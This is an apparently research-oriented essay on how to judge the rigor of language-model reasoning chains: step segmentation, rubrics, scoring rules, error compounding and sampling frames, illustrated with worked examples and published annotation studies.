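A missing case is awkward to mark because there is no text to mark. If the main proof omits a case, the annotator fails its last step. If the proof of an intermediate result omits a case, the annotator fails the step that states this result and every later step that depends on it. The example in the instructions is a proof about all real numbers, divided into positive and negative numbers, in which the model proves the positive case only for whole numbers. The step that concludes the positive case therefore fails. The example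 also omits zero, so under the same rules the proof's last step would fail even if the model repaired the positive case.

Two human verdicts illustrate the standard. The annotators failed a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for one input and then treated it as true in general. They also failed a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 cited Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out. The step ignored one branch of the case analysis and did not specify the estimate it needed from the theorem. An open model that the researchers tested as a grader had accepted both steps.

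The annotators marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct, or 58%. The share of well-reasoned steps may be higher, because some of the other steps may contain good reasoning from a bad starting point. Fully correct solutions were much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. The percentages that Pandit and colleagues report for machine graders imply that 42 of all 200 solutions were fully correct.

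Other standards for proofs are more lenient. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) accepted a proof if it would earn at least five of seven points in full grading. The instructions in *BrokenMath* (2025) allow only a small penalty for missing an edge case that is easy to settle or making a small computational slip that is easy to fix. Annotators for *Hard2Verify*, by contrast, had to record every error, however minor. The same proof could therefore pass under one set of instructions and fail under another, even if the graders agreed about the mathematics.

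### Borderline steps

**Skipped steps.** Almost every chain of thought omits something, and there is no agreed limit on how much it may omit. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a statement that a part of something is present in that thing, which annotators for one dataset considered necessary to an explanation and annotators for another did not. Saparov and He avoid the problem by reporting results both with skipping allowed and with it disallowed. The share of correct proofs corresponded better to answer accuracy when they allowed skipping. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models often skipped steps they could have supplied.

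*BrokenMath* instructs the grader to judge gaps by the work needed to fill them. A solution may skip a short computation but not a long stretch of algebra, even if it outlines the method. Calling a step trivial when it isn't obvious is a serious fault, and the grader is to assume that the model did not know how to derive the step, because the prompt told the model not to skip steps. That assumption is justified only if the prompt contained such an instruction, so it can cause problems when researchers compare two prompting methods. If only one prompt demands full working, an omission that breaks the instructions under that prompt may be ordinary brevity under the other.

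**Vague steps.** Raters have to decide what a vague step means before they can judge it, and two raters may decide differently. Jacovi and colleagues studied steps on which no more than two of five raters had chosen the same label. Among 52 such inferences, 31% involved an unclear reference or standard of comparison, and 42% involved a calculation or a unit. Among 199 factual steps, 24% of the disputes came from the definitions of the rating categories. Better wording in the instructions might have prevented some of those.

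REVEAL's own questionnaire has an ambiguity of this kind. Raters judge whether the inference in a step is "consistent with the previous steps", whereas the formal definition requires that the step can be inferred from them. In one of the team's examples, the premises are that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, and the conclusion is that a black widow would have use for peaches. The conclusion is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them. Jacovi and colleagues count it as a logical error, but a rater who took the questionnaire's wording literally might accept it.

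**Harmless irrelevant statements.** In REVEAL, an irrelevant step does not invalidate a chain. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) gives a step a negative label if it is clearly repetitive, irrelevant or unproductive, even if it is valid. That is sensible for a project that aims to make models explore more efficiently, but in a rigor rating it would confuse long-windedness with bad reasoning. This penalty would also rarely matter for chains like REVEAL's, where raters found 98.6% of steps relevant.

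Irrelevant statements that are *false* raise the separate question of whether harmless errors count. That choice made a large difference in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues. Researchers can avoid committing to one rule by having raters record whether the answer depended on the false statement.

**Plausible common-sense claims.** In another REVEAL example, the question is whether more people visit Taco Bell than Roy Rogers each year. The chain of thought's premises are that Taco Bell has thousands of locations and Roy Rogers fewer than 500, and its conclusion is that Taco Bell gets more visitors. Jacovi and colleagues list this chain as correct. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since a few very busy restaurants could outdraw many quiet ones, but most people would accept the missing premise that a company with far more restaurants usually has more customers. The black widow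 inference would need the premise that spiders have some use for fruit, which few people would grant. When raters write out the missing premise, other people can check a specific claim instead of relying on the rater's feeling that the step is plausible.

**True conclusions from bad inferences.** A rater can easily pass a bad inference by mistake if its conclusion is true, because a rater who recognizes the conclusion as true may not look closely at how the chain reached it. In one of Saparov and He's examples, a chain uses an invented rule, that every carnivore is a cat, to conclude that Fae is a cat. The conclusion is true because the question had already stated it, but the inference is still bad.

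A good test is to change a detail that the argument doesn't use and see whether the conclusion still holds. In the museum chain, the conclusion that the two adults pay more than the three children was based on an adult ticket costing more than a child ticket. An adult ticket also costs more at weekends, at 10 euros compared with 7 for a child, but then the adults pay 20 euros and the children pay 21.

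### Grading the rhyming-word example

Wan and colleagues print one pair of chains in full. The question is which of "bib", "job" and "sob" does not rhyme. The SR-FoT chain ends with the correct answer, "bib", while the ordinary chain ends with "job".

The verdicts below use two standards. Under the loose standard, a step passes if it is true and an ordinary reader would accept it without further argument. Under the strict standard, which draws on *Hard2Verify*, the chain must also justify any claim that decides the answer. The steps are paraphrased.

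| Ordinary chain | Loose | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The question asks which word does not rhyme. | Pass | Pass |
| 2. The options are "bib", "job" and "sob". | Pass | Pass |
| 3. We need to consider the ending sounds. | Pass | Pass |
| 4. "Bib" and "sob" both end in a "b" sound, so they rhyme. | Fail | Fail |
| 5. "Job" ends in a different sound, "b", so it rhymes with neither. | Fail | Fail |
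| 6. Therefore "job" does not rhyme with the others. | Fail | Fail |

This chain would fail under any reasonable standard. Step 4 starts from a true premise, but a shared final consonant isn't enough for a rhyme. Step 5 is partly right, since "job" does not rhyme with "bib", but it is still unsound because it contradicts step 4 by calling the same "b" sound different. Step 6 follows from step 5 and is false.

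| SR-FoT chain | Loose | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. We need to understand rhyme and compare the sounds of the words. | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Rhyming words have similar ending sounds, typically the vowel and consonant of the final syllable. | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Which word has a different ending sound? | No verdict | No verdict |
| 4. "Bib" has a different ending sound from the others. | Pass | Fail |
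| 5. So "bib" does not rhyme with "job" and "sob". | Pass | Fail |

The result depends on step 4. Wan and colleagues credit it with correctly distinguishing the ending sounds, but it contains only the claim that they differ, without mentioning the vowels. If "ending sound" meant the last sound of the word, that claim would be false, because all three words end in "b". It is true only in the sense given in step 2, which includes the vowel.

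One could argue for accepting it anyway, because every argument has to start from something and any English speaker can check this claim by saying the words aloud. A fuller version, such as "'bib' ends in -ib, while 'job' and 'sob' end in -ob", would also be an assertion about pronunciation.

The fuller version, however, gives the reader something specific to compare. Step 2 ties rhyme to ending sounds, so saying that "bib" has a different ending sound nearly repeats that it does not rhyme, which is what the model had to work out. If the model had written "job" instead of "bib" in step 4, the chain would have continued just as smoothly to the wrong answer, and nothing in the earlier steps would have counted against it. Step 4 is therefore a true premise but not a justified step. The model was prompted to think step by step at this stage, yet the printed output contains no steps before the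 claim.

Step 5 fails the strict standard because its only evidence about "bib" comes from step 4. A very strict rater might also object that the chain never checks whether "job" and "sob" rhyme with each other. That objection is weaker, because the question implies that exactly one word is the odd one out.

The SR-FoT chain is rigorous under the loose standard but not the strict one, while the chain from ordinary prompting is rigorous under neither. One printed example can't show how often SR-FoT chains rely on such assertions, but if they often do, a stricter definition would shrink the method's advantage in rigor rate.

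### A model rubric

The rules below are for short question-answering tasks like the three Wan and colleagues used. Mathematical proofs need rules closer to the *Hard2Verify* instructions. Before grading starts, the research team names a source of facts for each dataset, such as the supplied passage for BoolQ and a particular encyclopedia for StrategyQA. The team also keeps a shared list of everyday premises it has accepted or rejected, so that raters judge the same gap the same way in every chain. For each failed step, the rater notes the number of the rule it broke.

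1. Grade statements only. A question, a plan or a list of the options passes unless it misstates the task.
2. Read a vague term in the sense the chain has given it. If the chain has given it none, and two ordinary readings lead to different verdicts, fail the step as unclear.
3. Pass a factual claim if it is in the question, in the named source or on the list of accepted premises. Otherwise fail it, and record whether the source contradicted the claim or did not mention it.
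4. Redo every calculation. A wrong result fails the step even if the final answer is unaffected.
5. To judge an inference, assume that its premises are true and write down anything it still needs, in one sentence. Pass the step if it needs nothing more, or if the sentence passes rule 3 and does not merely repeat the conclusion. For questions about what is likely, the sentence may contain "usually".
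6. If you can name a case that the question allows and the chain has not covered, fail the step that draws a conclusion about all cases.
7. Fail a step that gives the answer in other words without a reason, unless an earlier step supplies the reason or the named source states the answer outright. The claim that "bib" has a different ending sound fails here.
8. If two statements contradict each other, write down both and fail the later one. If the later one openly corrects the earlier one, fail the earlier one instead.
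9. Pass a true statement that the answer does not need. Fail a false one, but record that the answer did not depend on it.

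## Dividing a chain into steps and scoring the whole

A rater who applies these rules still needs to know where each step begins and ends, and how to combine the verdicts on the steps into a verdict on the chain. Either choice can change the chain's score, even if the reasoning stays the same.

An invented question makes the differences easy to compare. A market stall sells 40 jars of honey at 12 euros and 30 jars of jam at 7 euros. The stall costs 250 euros to rent, and each empty jar costs 1 euro. What is the profit? The right answer is 370 euros. A model writes six steps:

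1. The honey brings in 40 × 12 = 480 euros.
2. The jam brings in 30 × 7 = 210 euros.
3. Together they bring in 480 + 210 = 680 euros.
4. After the rent, 680 − 250 = 430 euros remain.
5. The jars cost 40 + 30 = 70 euros.
6. The profit is 430 − 70 = 360 euros.

Step 3 is a fresh mistake, because the sum is 690. Steps 4 and 6 are carried-forward errors, meaning the model reasoned correctly from an earlier mistake. Step 5 is right and does not depend on step 3.

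### Where one step ends

The simplest methods cut the chain at every sentence or every line break. Software can do either, so all raters work on the same steps. But a sentence may contain several inferences or none, and line breaks reflect layout as much as logic. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that the line breaks of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, do not consistently match units of thought. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond the First Error* to cutting at blank lines, because it splits connected ideas and gives annotators of long chains far too many steps to label. They instead had a language model regroup about 2,000 chains into self-contained steps.

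Dividing a chain by inference gives each step exactly one conclusion. *DAG-MATH* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a conclusion together with its justification and the earlier steps it relies on. This suits a check for soundness because the rater can see what the step starts from. But someone has to divide the chain, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to do it.

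Researchers can also ask the model to mark its own steps. Zhang and colleagues showed models four worked examples in their format, and the models then wrote numbered steps with the justification, sources and conclusion labeled separately. Raters then don't have to divide the chain, but the instruction becomes part of the prompting method and may change the reasoning. The effect seems to have been small here, because ordinary chains that other models had converted into the format got similar scores. Such labels would be hard to use in a comparison like the one by Wan and colleagues, because the layout of the steps is part of what distinguishes SR-FoT from ordinary prompting.

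The table shows how the cut affects the stall chain if carried-forward errors count as errors.

| Version of the chain | Correct steps | First error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As written | 3 of 6 (50%) | Step 3 |
| Steps 1 to 3 merged into one sentence | 1 of 4 (25%) | Step 1 |
| Two opening remarks added, such as "We need to find the profit" | 5 of 8 (63%) | Step 5 |

The arithmetic is identical in all three versions, but the share of correct steps ranges from 25% to 63%. Requiring every step to pass gives the same verdict each time, which is a good reason to prefer that rule when chains have different layouts. The verdict still depends on raters finding the mistake, and they may miss a wrong sum more easily in the middle of a long sentence.

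### Separating premise errors from inference errors

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, split chains into sentences and then examined each one. They took 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants that resemble the originals but have different answers. In one variant, three ants at the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all go the same way, so no two can collide head-on. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families gave 3/4 as the probability of a collision, the answer to the original puzzle, in which each ant chooses its own direction.

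To analyze the steps, the team sampled 50 chains on the variants, ten from each of five open models. Three raters split every sentence into a premise and a conclusion and chose one of five labels.

| Premise | Conclusion | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right, and follows from the premise | Logically sound step |
| Right | Wrong | Deductive failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Compounded failure |
| Wrong | Right by coincidence | Fortuitous correctness |
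| Any | None, only a restatement | Declarative statement |

The raters also recorded the source of each premise error, such as a distorted clue or an assumption that no clue supports. A "cascading error" is a premise that directly inherits a mistake from an earlier conclusion. In the ant puzzle, the claim that each ant has two choices distorts the clue, and a later step that relies on eight equally likely outcomes inherits the mistake. Steps 4 and 6 of the stall chain also contain cascading errors.

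Depending on the model, 46% to 51% of steps were logically sound, 25% to 35% were deductive or compounded failures, and under 6% were right by coincidence. Another 17% to 19% were restatements, so the pass rate depends on how they are counted. It is 63% to 70% if restatements count as passes and about 55% to 63% if they are excluded. Cascading errors made up 17% to 20% of premise errors, so most premise errors were new.

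Some of the errors listed in the table as premise errors are invalid inferences by the usual definition. The largest group of premise errors, at 24% to 27%, is "insufficient evidence", which means the premise is true but does not support the conclusion. The counts therefore overstate how often the models started from a false premise.

Pairs of raters agreed 89% to 93% of the time, or 90.7% on average. These figures are not corrected for chance, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not say whether they refer to the five main labels or the finer ones. They also leave unclear whether the percentages for steps come from the human raters or from a GPT-4o grader that matched those raters 71% of the time. The guidelines required raters to mark an error when in doubt, which probably lowered the share of sound steps.

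### Four scoring rules

Once every step has a verdict, there are four common ways to score the chain.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states that a chain is correct if and only if every step is correct. Wan and colleagues used this rule, and the rigor rate depends on it.

**Share of steps correct.** The score is the number of correct steps divided by the number of steps.

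**Position of the first error.** Annotators for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) marked only the first logical error in each chain and ignored later ones, which might depend on it. Jia and colleagues argue that the correctness of any single step after an error is ill-defined, so they label the whole chain up to each point. This label can change only once, because an error remains in the chain however it continues.

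**Points with deductions.** Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, used a rubric from 0 to 10 for ReasoningMath-Plus, a set of 150 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with a list of the assertions that a solution needs. Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or a related field gave up to 7 points for covering the list and 3 for the right answer. They then deducted up to 1 point each for repetition, for an early first error, and for a lack of rigor, such as an unfinished case analysis or a missing proof that a solution is the best possible. If the list has *N* assertions and the first serious error is at step *k*, the deduction for that error is

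1 − (*k* − 1)/*N*.

The table applies each rule to the stall chain. The points score uses the six steps with correct figures as the required assertions and assumes no deductions for repetition or rigor.

| Rule | Carried-forward errors count | Carried-forward errors forgiven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All steps must pass | Fail | Fail |
| Share of steps correct | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Position of the first error | Step 3 | Step 3 |
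| Points out of 10 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

Under the all-steps rule, forgiving carried-forward errors never changes whether a chain passes, because such an error always follows a fresh one that already fails the chain. Researchers who report only a rigor rate therefore don't need to decide whether to forgive these errors, but those who report a share of steps or a points score do, since here the choice nearly doubles the result.

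The argument for forgiving carried-forward errors is that one slip should not make several steps lose credit, especially when an early slip lowers the score more than a late one only because of its position. The argument against is that a mistake can make the remaining work easier than the original problem, so later steps earn credit too easily. A mistake can also lead to an absurd result, such as a negative number of jars, that a careful reasoner would have questioned. *Hard2Verify* instructs raters to mark carried-forward errors as wrong. If raters label fresh and carried-forward errors separately, readers can compute the score both ways.

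The points rubric is a poor substitute for a rigor rate because a solution that never justifies a crucial claim can still score as high as 9 out of 10 if it covers the whole list and reaches the right answer.

### A formula that penalizes early errors

To score solutions without people, Zheng and colleagues used the same lists of required assertions, which have 2 to 10 entries and 4.65 on average. Models wrote numbered steps, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, marked each step 1 or 0 against the list, accepting paraphrases. For a solution with *N* steps, the score is

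10 × (steps marked 1)/*N* − length penalty − early-error penalty,

with a minimum of zero. The length penalty depends on *r*, the difference between *N* and the reference length divided by the reference length. It equals 4*r*e<sup>*r*</sup>, or one and a half times that if the solution is too short, up to a limit of 3 points. The early-error penalty is 5 points for an error at step 1, shrinks as the first error comes later, and disappears after step 25.

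Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, of which 996 had the right answer. Of those, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. Zheng and colleagues call these "lucky guesses", which is too strong because the penalties can give a mostly sound solution a very low score. Suppose a solution has six steps, the reference length is four, and only step 1 is wrong. It starts with 8.3 points, loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, and ends with 0.3.

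The 6.6% figure is more useful as a lower bound on the share of right answers that would fail with the same grader if every step had to pass. A solution with no failed steps can't score below 7, so each of the 66 had at least one failed step. Other right answers with failed steps may have scored above 3, so the share could be higher.

Gemini's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Adding the penalties to a grader given only the reference answer improved its correlation slightly, from 0.637 to 0.642, and improved a smaller trained grader's from 0.604 to 0.633. Some of this improvement arises because the human rubric also deducts points for early errors. Gemini agreed with the annotators more closely when given only the reference answer than when given the reference steps (a weighted kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.44). Zheng and colleagues suspect that a grader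 without the reference steps is more likely to accept valid solutions that use a different approach.

### Why long chains fail more often

The all-steps rule is harsher on long chains. Suppose each step is sound with probability *p*, and whether one step is sound has no bearing on the others. Two steps are then both sound with probability *p* × *p*, three with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, and all *n* steps with probability

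*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Steps | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

A model that gets 97% of its steps right therefore writes a rigorous chain 86% of the time if it needs 5 steps, but 63% of the time if it needs 15. To write a rigorous 15-step chain 90% of the time, it would have to get 99.3% of its steps right. Chain lengths can differ this much between models on the same puzzles. Among the wrong answers that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined, Llama's chains averaged 5 sentences and Qwen's 51, although Qwen had the most correct answers of the five models.

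Dividing the same text into more steps does not lower the rate. If each of five long steps contains three inferences, and each inference is sound with probability 0.97, then a long step is sound with probability 0.91 and all five are sound with probability 0.63, the same as for 15 short steps. Additional reasoning that could go wrong does lower the rate, which puts prompting methods that elicit longer chains at a disadvantage.

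Independence is only an approximation, because a model generates each step from all the earlier ones. The exact formula multiplies together each step's probability of being sound given that all earlier steps are sound. The simple version assumes that these probabilities all equal *p*, which there is good reason to doubt.

The risk of error changes along the chain. Zheng and colleagues found that first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. If the risk were constant, they would be most common at step 1, because a chain can have its first error later only if step 1 is correct. The risk may be low at the start because opening steps often just restate the problem.

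Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half the questions and 95% on the other half. The average is still 97%, but the model writes a rigorous 15-step chain 66% of the time, compared with 63% if it got 97% of steps right on every question. For 50-step chains, the figures are 34% and 22%. Errors cluster in the chains for hard questions, which leaves more of the other chains free of errors.

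If carried-forward errors count as errors, the overall share of correct steps is lower than *p*, and a researcher who puts that share into the formula will predict too few rigorous chains. Estimating *p* properly means counting the steps in each chain only up to and including its first error.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme illustration. In their toy model, two lines of reasoning start from the same point, but one leads to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. At each step the model picks the next statement from either line with equal probability. It reaches the right answer half the time, however long the lines are. The probability that it reaches the right answer without using any statement from the wrong line is (1/2)<sup>*L* − 1</sup>, where *L* is the length of a line, or 1 in 16 for a length of 5.

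### All-steps validity in a test of logic

*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the all-steps rule to logic problems. Each step was checked for validity and atomicity, following Saparov and He, and for relevance. A step counted as relevant only if a later step used its conclusion. A chain passed on each measure only if all its steps did.

| Model | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
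| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 56.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on proofs in ordinary language | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 answered more problems correctly than the trained Llama model on three of the four test sets and nearly the same number on the fourth, but Llama produced three times as many fully valid chains. Zhou and colleagues had trained Llama on worked proofs for two of the four kinds of problem, and this training probably also taught it what a step should look like.

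Adding relevance to the definition of rigor could erase Llama's lead. At most 8.5% of the trained model's chains can be both fully valid and fully relevant, compared with at most 7.6% of GPT-4o's. The rubric above avoids this problem because it passes statements that are true but unneeded.

GPT-4.1-mini judged validity and atomicity, and in a manual check of 200 steps it was right more than 98% of the time. But grading errors compound over a chain, as reasoning errors do. A grader, human or model, that wrongly failed 2% of sound steps would fail 26% of sound 15-step chains.

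### Mistakes that the model corrects

The mistakes so far all stayed in the argument, but reasoning models often try an approach, reject it and start again. Marjanović and colleagues print part of such a trace, the text a model writes while thinking. DeepSeek-R1 had to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. It treated the three as a block and got the correct answer, 720. It then fixed Pierre's seat and got 240, which omits every seating with Pierre at one end of the group. It returned to 240 several times and later got 480. If one false step is enough to fail a chain, this trace fails whatever its final answer, even though it contains a correct argument.

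*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies to rely on hand annotation. Its dataset, DeltaBench, has 1,236 long chains from three families of reasoning models, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Cutting at blank lines produced too many small steps, so the team had GPT-4 group them into about 16 sections per chain, each dealing with one subtask.

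Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked whether each section tried a new strategy, helped reach the answer, contained an error or reconsidered earlier work. They marked every faulty section, not just the first, and wrote a correction. About 68% of the reconsiderations did not lead to a right answer, and 27% of the reasoning was redundant. The team had selected chains that were likely to contain errors, so these rates are not typical of the models.

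Yang and colleagues label a step that follows a mistake as wrong if it builds on the mistake ("error propagation") and as right if it corrects the mistake or begins a sound new approach ("error cessation"). They also tested three existing machine graders on solutions with right answers. The graders accepted 79% to 98% of the solutions without faulty steps, but 27% to 88% of those in which the model made and corrected a mistake.

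Whether those rejections were wrong depends on the scoring rule. Under the labeling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a step is flawed if the model later had to repair an error that began there, even if the answer is right. Yang and colleagues would also mark that step wrong. It remains open whether a whole chain should fail for a wrong step that the model has withdrawn.

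For a rigor rate, a mistake that the chain later withdraws generally should not fail the whole chain. A chain is an argument for an answer, and a withdrawn claim is no longer part of that argument. Under the rubric above, the withdrawn step still fails, but the chain can pass if the remaining steps are sound and none of them relies on the mistake.

Suppose the model continues the stall chain with "Wait, 480 + 210 is 690, not 680" and then "So the profit is 690 − 250 − 70 = 370 euros." The new steps replace steps 3, 4 and 6, and all the remaining steps are sound, so the chain passes. If the model corrects the sum but still answers 360, the chain fails.

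Raters have to check the repair itself, not just look for words like "wait". *FoE* (2026) sorts models' responses to their own errors into true corrections, fake corrections and refusals to correct. In the first solution within a trace, 67.1% of these responses were true corrections, 32.4% were fake and 0.5% were refusals. Raters should also record each corrected mistake so that researchers can report the rate under the stricter rule.

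### Raw trace, summary or write-up

A rater may have as many as three texts to grade from a reasoning model: the raw trace, the provider's summary of it, and the write-up that accompanies the answer. These can be very different. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce DeepSeek-R1's response to a question about how many bolts of fiber a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The trace reaches 3 and then raises repeated doubts about what "half that much" refers to, while the write-up has three short steps and no doubts.

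Some providers do not release the raw trace. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) counted phrases that signal self-correction, but had only summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Summaries are a bad basis for a rigor rating because they may leave out a false step or a necessary justification, and a rater can't tell whether a fault comes from the reasoning or the summarizing.

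Zhang and colleagues graded only the write-up. They accept that a model may hit dead ends while thinking, but expect it to present a finished argument. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, turning on thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer accuracy from 52.4% to 64.0%, and the share of write-ups with what they call perfect reasoning from 17.0% to 35.9%. Reasoning counts as perfect if the answer is right and every step before it is used later. This measure does not test whether each step is true, so it is not a rigor rate.

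In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave 28 reasoning models 422 very easy questions and had DeepSeek-V3 check both the answers and the reasoning traces. Accurate models such as DeepSeek-R1 almost never gave a right answer after a trace that contained errors, but weaker models often did.

The text to grade should depend on the purpose of the rating. To judge explanations, raters should grade the write-up, since that is what the user reads. The write-up also suits most comparisons of prompting methods, provided both methods produce one. Raters should not use the trace to fill gaps in a write-up, because the reader may never see the trace. To check training data, they should grade whatever text the new model will learn from. If that includes raw traces, corrected mistakes may be useful examples, but uncorrected mistakes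 still need a label.

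## Choosing which chains to grade

A test of a prompting method can produce thousands of chains, more than people can read carefully, so researchers grade a sample. The sampling frame is the set of outputs they draw from. Two studies that use the same model, questions and definition of rigor can still report very different rates if one samples from all outputs and the other only from those with right answers.

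### What each frame measures

| Sampling frame | Question it answers | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All outputs | How often does the model write a rigorous chain for questions like these? | Comparing prompting methods |
| Right answers only | When the answer is right, how often is the reasoning sound too? | Checking whether accuracy is a fair guide to reasoning, or whether training data selected by answer is clean |
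| Wrong answers only | What went wrong? | Finding the weak part of a method, or faults in the answer key |

Only the rate for all outputs applies to someone who can't tell whether the model's answer is right, such as a clinician reading its advice. That rate is normally lower, and often much lower, than the rate for right answers.

Grading only chains that end in wrong answers is good for finding faults but can't show how common they are among all chains. When Wan and colleagues sorted 50 wrong SR-FoT answers per dataset by the stage that failed, they left out every case in which a bad premise still led to the right answer. If one kind of fault usually leads to a wrong answer and another rarely does, the first will look more common than it is.

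### Combining separate samples

Researchers sometimes grade chains with right answers separately from chains with wrong ones. This makes sense when one group is rare, since a random sample of 100 chains from a model with 95% accuracy would contain only about five wrong answers. But the two results can't simply be added together.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. Raters grade 50 chains with right answers and 50 with wrong ones, under a rule that ignores the final answer. They judge 45 of the right-answer chains and 5 of the wrong-answer chains to be sound. The resulting 50% pass rate understates the model's rigor rate, because wrong-answer chains make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the model's output.

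The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the output. If *a* is the answer accuracy, *r* the pass rate among right answers and *w* the pass rate among wrong answers, the overall rate is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w* = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The accuracy figure has to come from the same model, prompt and questions as the graded chains. This figure is usually available, because software can mark every final answer even when people can read only a hundred chains.

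If the rule also requires a correct final answer, *w* is zero and the rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The rigor rate can then never exceed the accuracy, and raters could skip the chains with wrong answers, though they would miss any correct chains marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

### Early studies and their frames

In 2022, Wei and colleagues graded chains with right answers separately from chains with wrong ones. The chains came from LaMDA 137B, an early Google language model, working on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They drew 50 chains at random from those with right answers. Two of these were right by coincidence according to the main text, but only one according to the appendix, which prints it. The problem is to find how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The chain works out that each group has 12 penguins,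 then gives 12 as the answer without subtracting the two groups from 36. The answer is right only because the remaining third is also 12 penguins.

The appendix also lists five chains with minor imperfections, which Wei and colleagues accepted. One contains the equation "60 - 1/3 = 40", meaning that a third of 60 workers quit. In another, guests ate 14 pieces of pie, but in the question 14 pieces were left over. Four of the five chains contain a false statement, and the fifth adds only a true but unneeded remark. A rater who rejected every chain containing a false statement would therefore pass 45 of the 50 chains instead of 49.

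A pass rate of 49 in 50 among chains with correct answers is weak evidence about LaMDA's reasoning in general, because the model answered only 14.3% of the questions correctly. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains with wrong answers, and all of them needed some repair. Of these, 8% had only a calculation error, 16% used the wrong numbers in their equations, 22% were missing one step, and 54% needed substantial changes. Since none of the wrong-answer chains passed, the overall pass rate is 0.143 × 0.98, or 14%.

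Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to elicit a chain. They checked chains from a version of GPT-3 on two datasets, sampling 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, 22% of the chains with right answers were incorrect. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the figure was 6%, or 2% when the prompt contained worked examples.

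The table converts these results to estimates for all outputs, assuming that no chain with a wrong answer was sound.

| Study and task | Answer accuracy | Sound among right answers | Estimated share of all chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues, GSM8K | 14.3% | 98% | 14% |
| Kojima and colleagues, MultiArith, "step by step" | 78.7% | 94% | 74% |
| Kojima and colleagues, MultiArith, worked examples | 93.0% | 98% | 91% |
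| Kojima and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | 64.6% | 78% | 50% |

The first and third rows have the same rate among right answers, but their overall rates are 14% and 91%.

The assumption about wrong answers is doubtful for CommonsenseQA. Kojima and colleagues attribute 62% of the wrong-answer chains there to a lack of common sense, and they say such chains are often logically correct. In one, the question is where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasons that toy cars are found in a child's room and that a child's room is found in a house, so it answers "house". The reference answer is "child's room", but Kojima and colleagues label the reasoning correct. If all the chains in that category passed, the overall rate would be 0.646 × 0.78 + 0.354 × 0.62, or 72% instead of 50%.

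For *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), one co-author, a medical expert, read 50 chains that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, generated when answering four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each chain, the expert noted whether it contained at least one error of each of three kinds.

| At least one instance of | Right answers (16) | Wrong answers (34) |
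| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect reasoning | 2 | 29 |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Misreading of the question | 1 | 17 |

A chain can appear in several rows, so the table gives only a range for the number of clean chains. Among the 16 right answers, four to seven chains had a fault, so 9 to 12 (56% to 75%) were clean. Among the 34 wrong answers, at most five were clean.

Liévin and colleagues call the 50 chains a subset but don't say how they chose it. Only 32% of its answers are right, compared with an average of 46% for the same prompts on the full test. A random draw of 50 independent chains would contain 16 or fewer right answers about 3% of the time. But the chains were not all independent. The paper includes three annotated chains for one question about a boy with leukemia, two of them with the same wrong answer, and such repeats make a lopsided sample more likely.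 Reweighting the chains with right and wrong answers to match the full test's accuracy lowers the share with incorrect reasoning from 62% to 52%.

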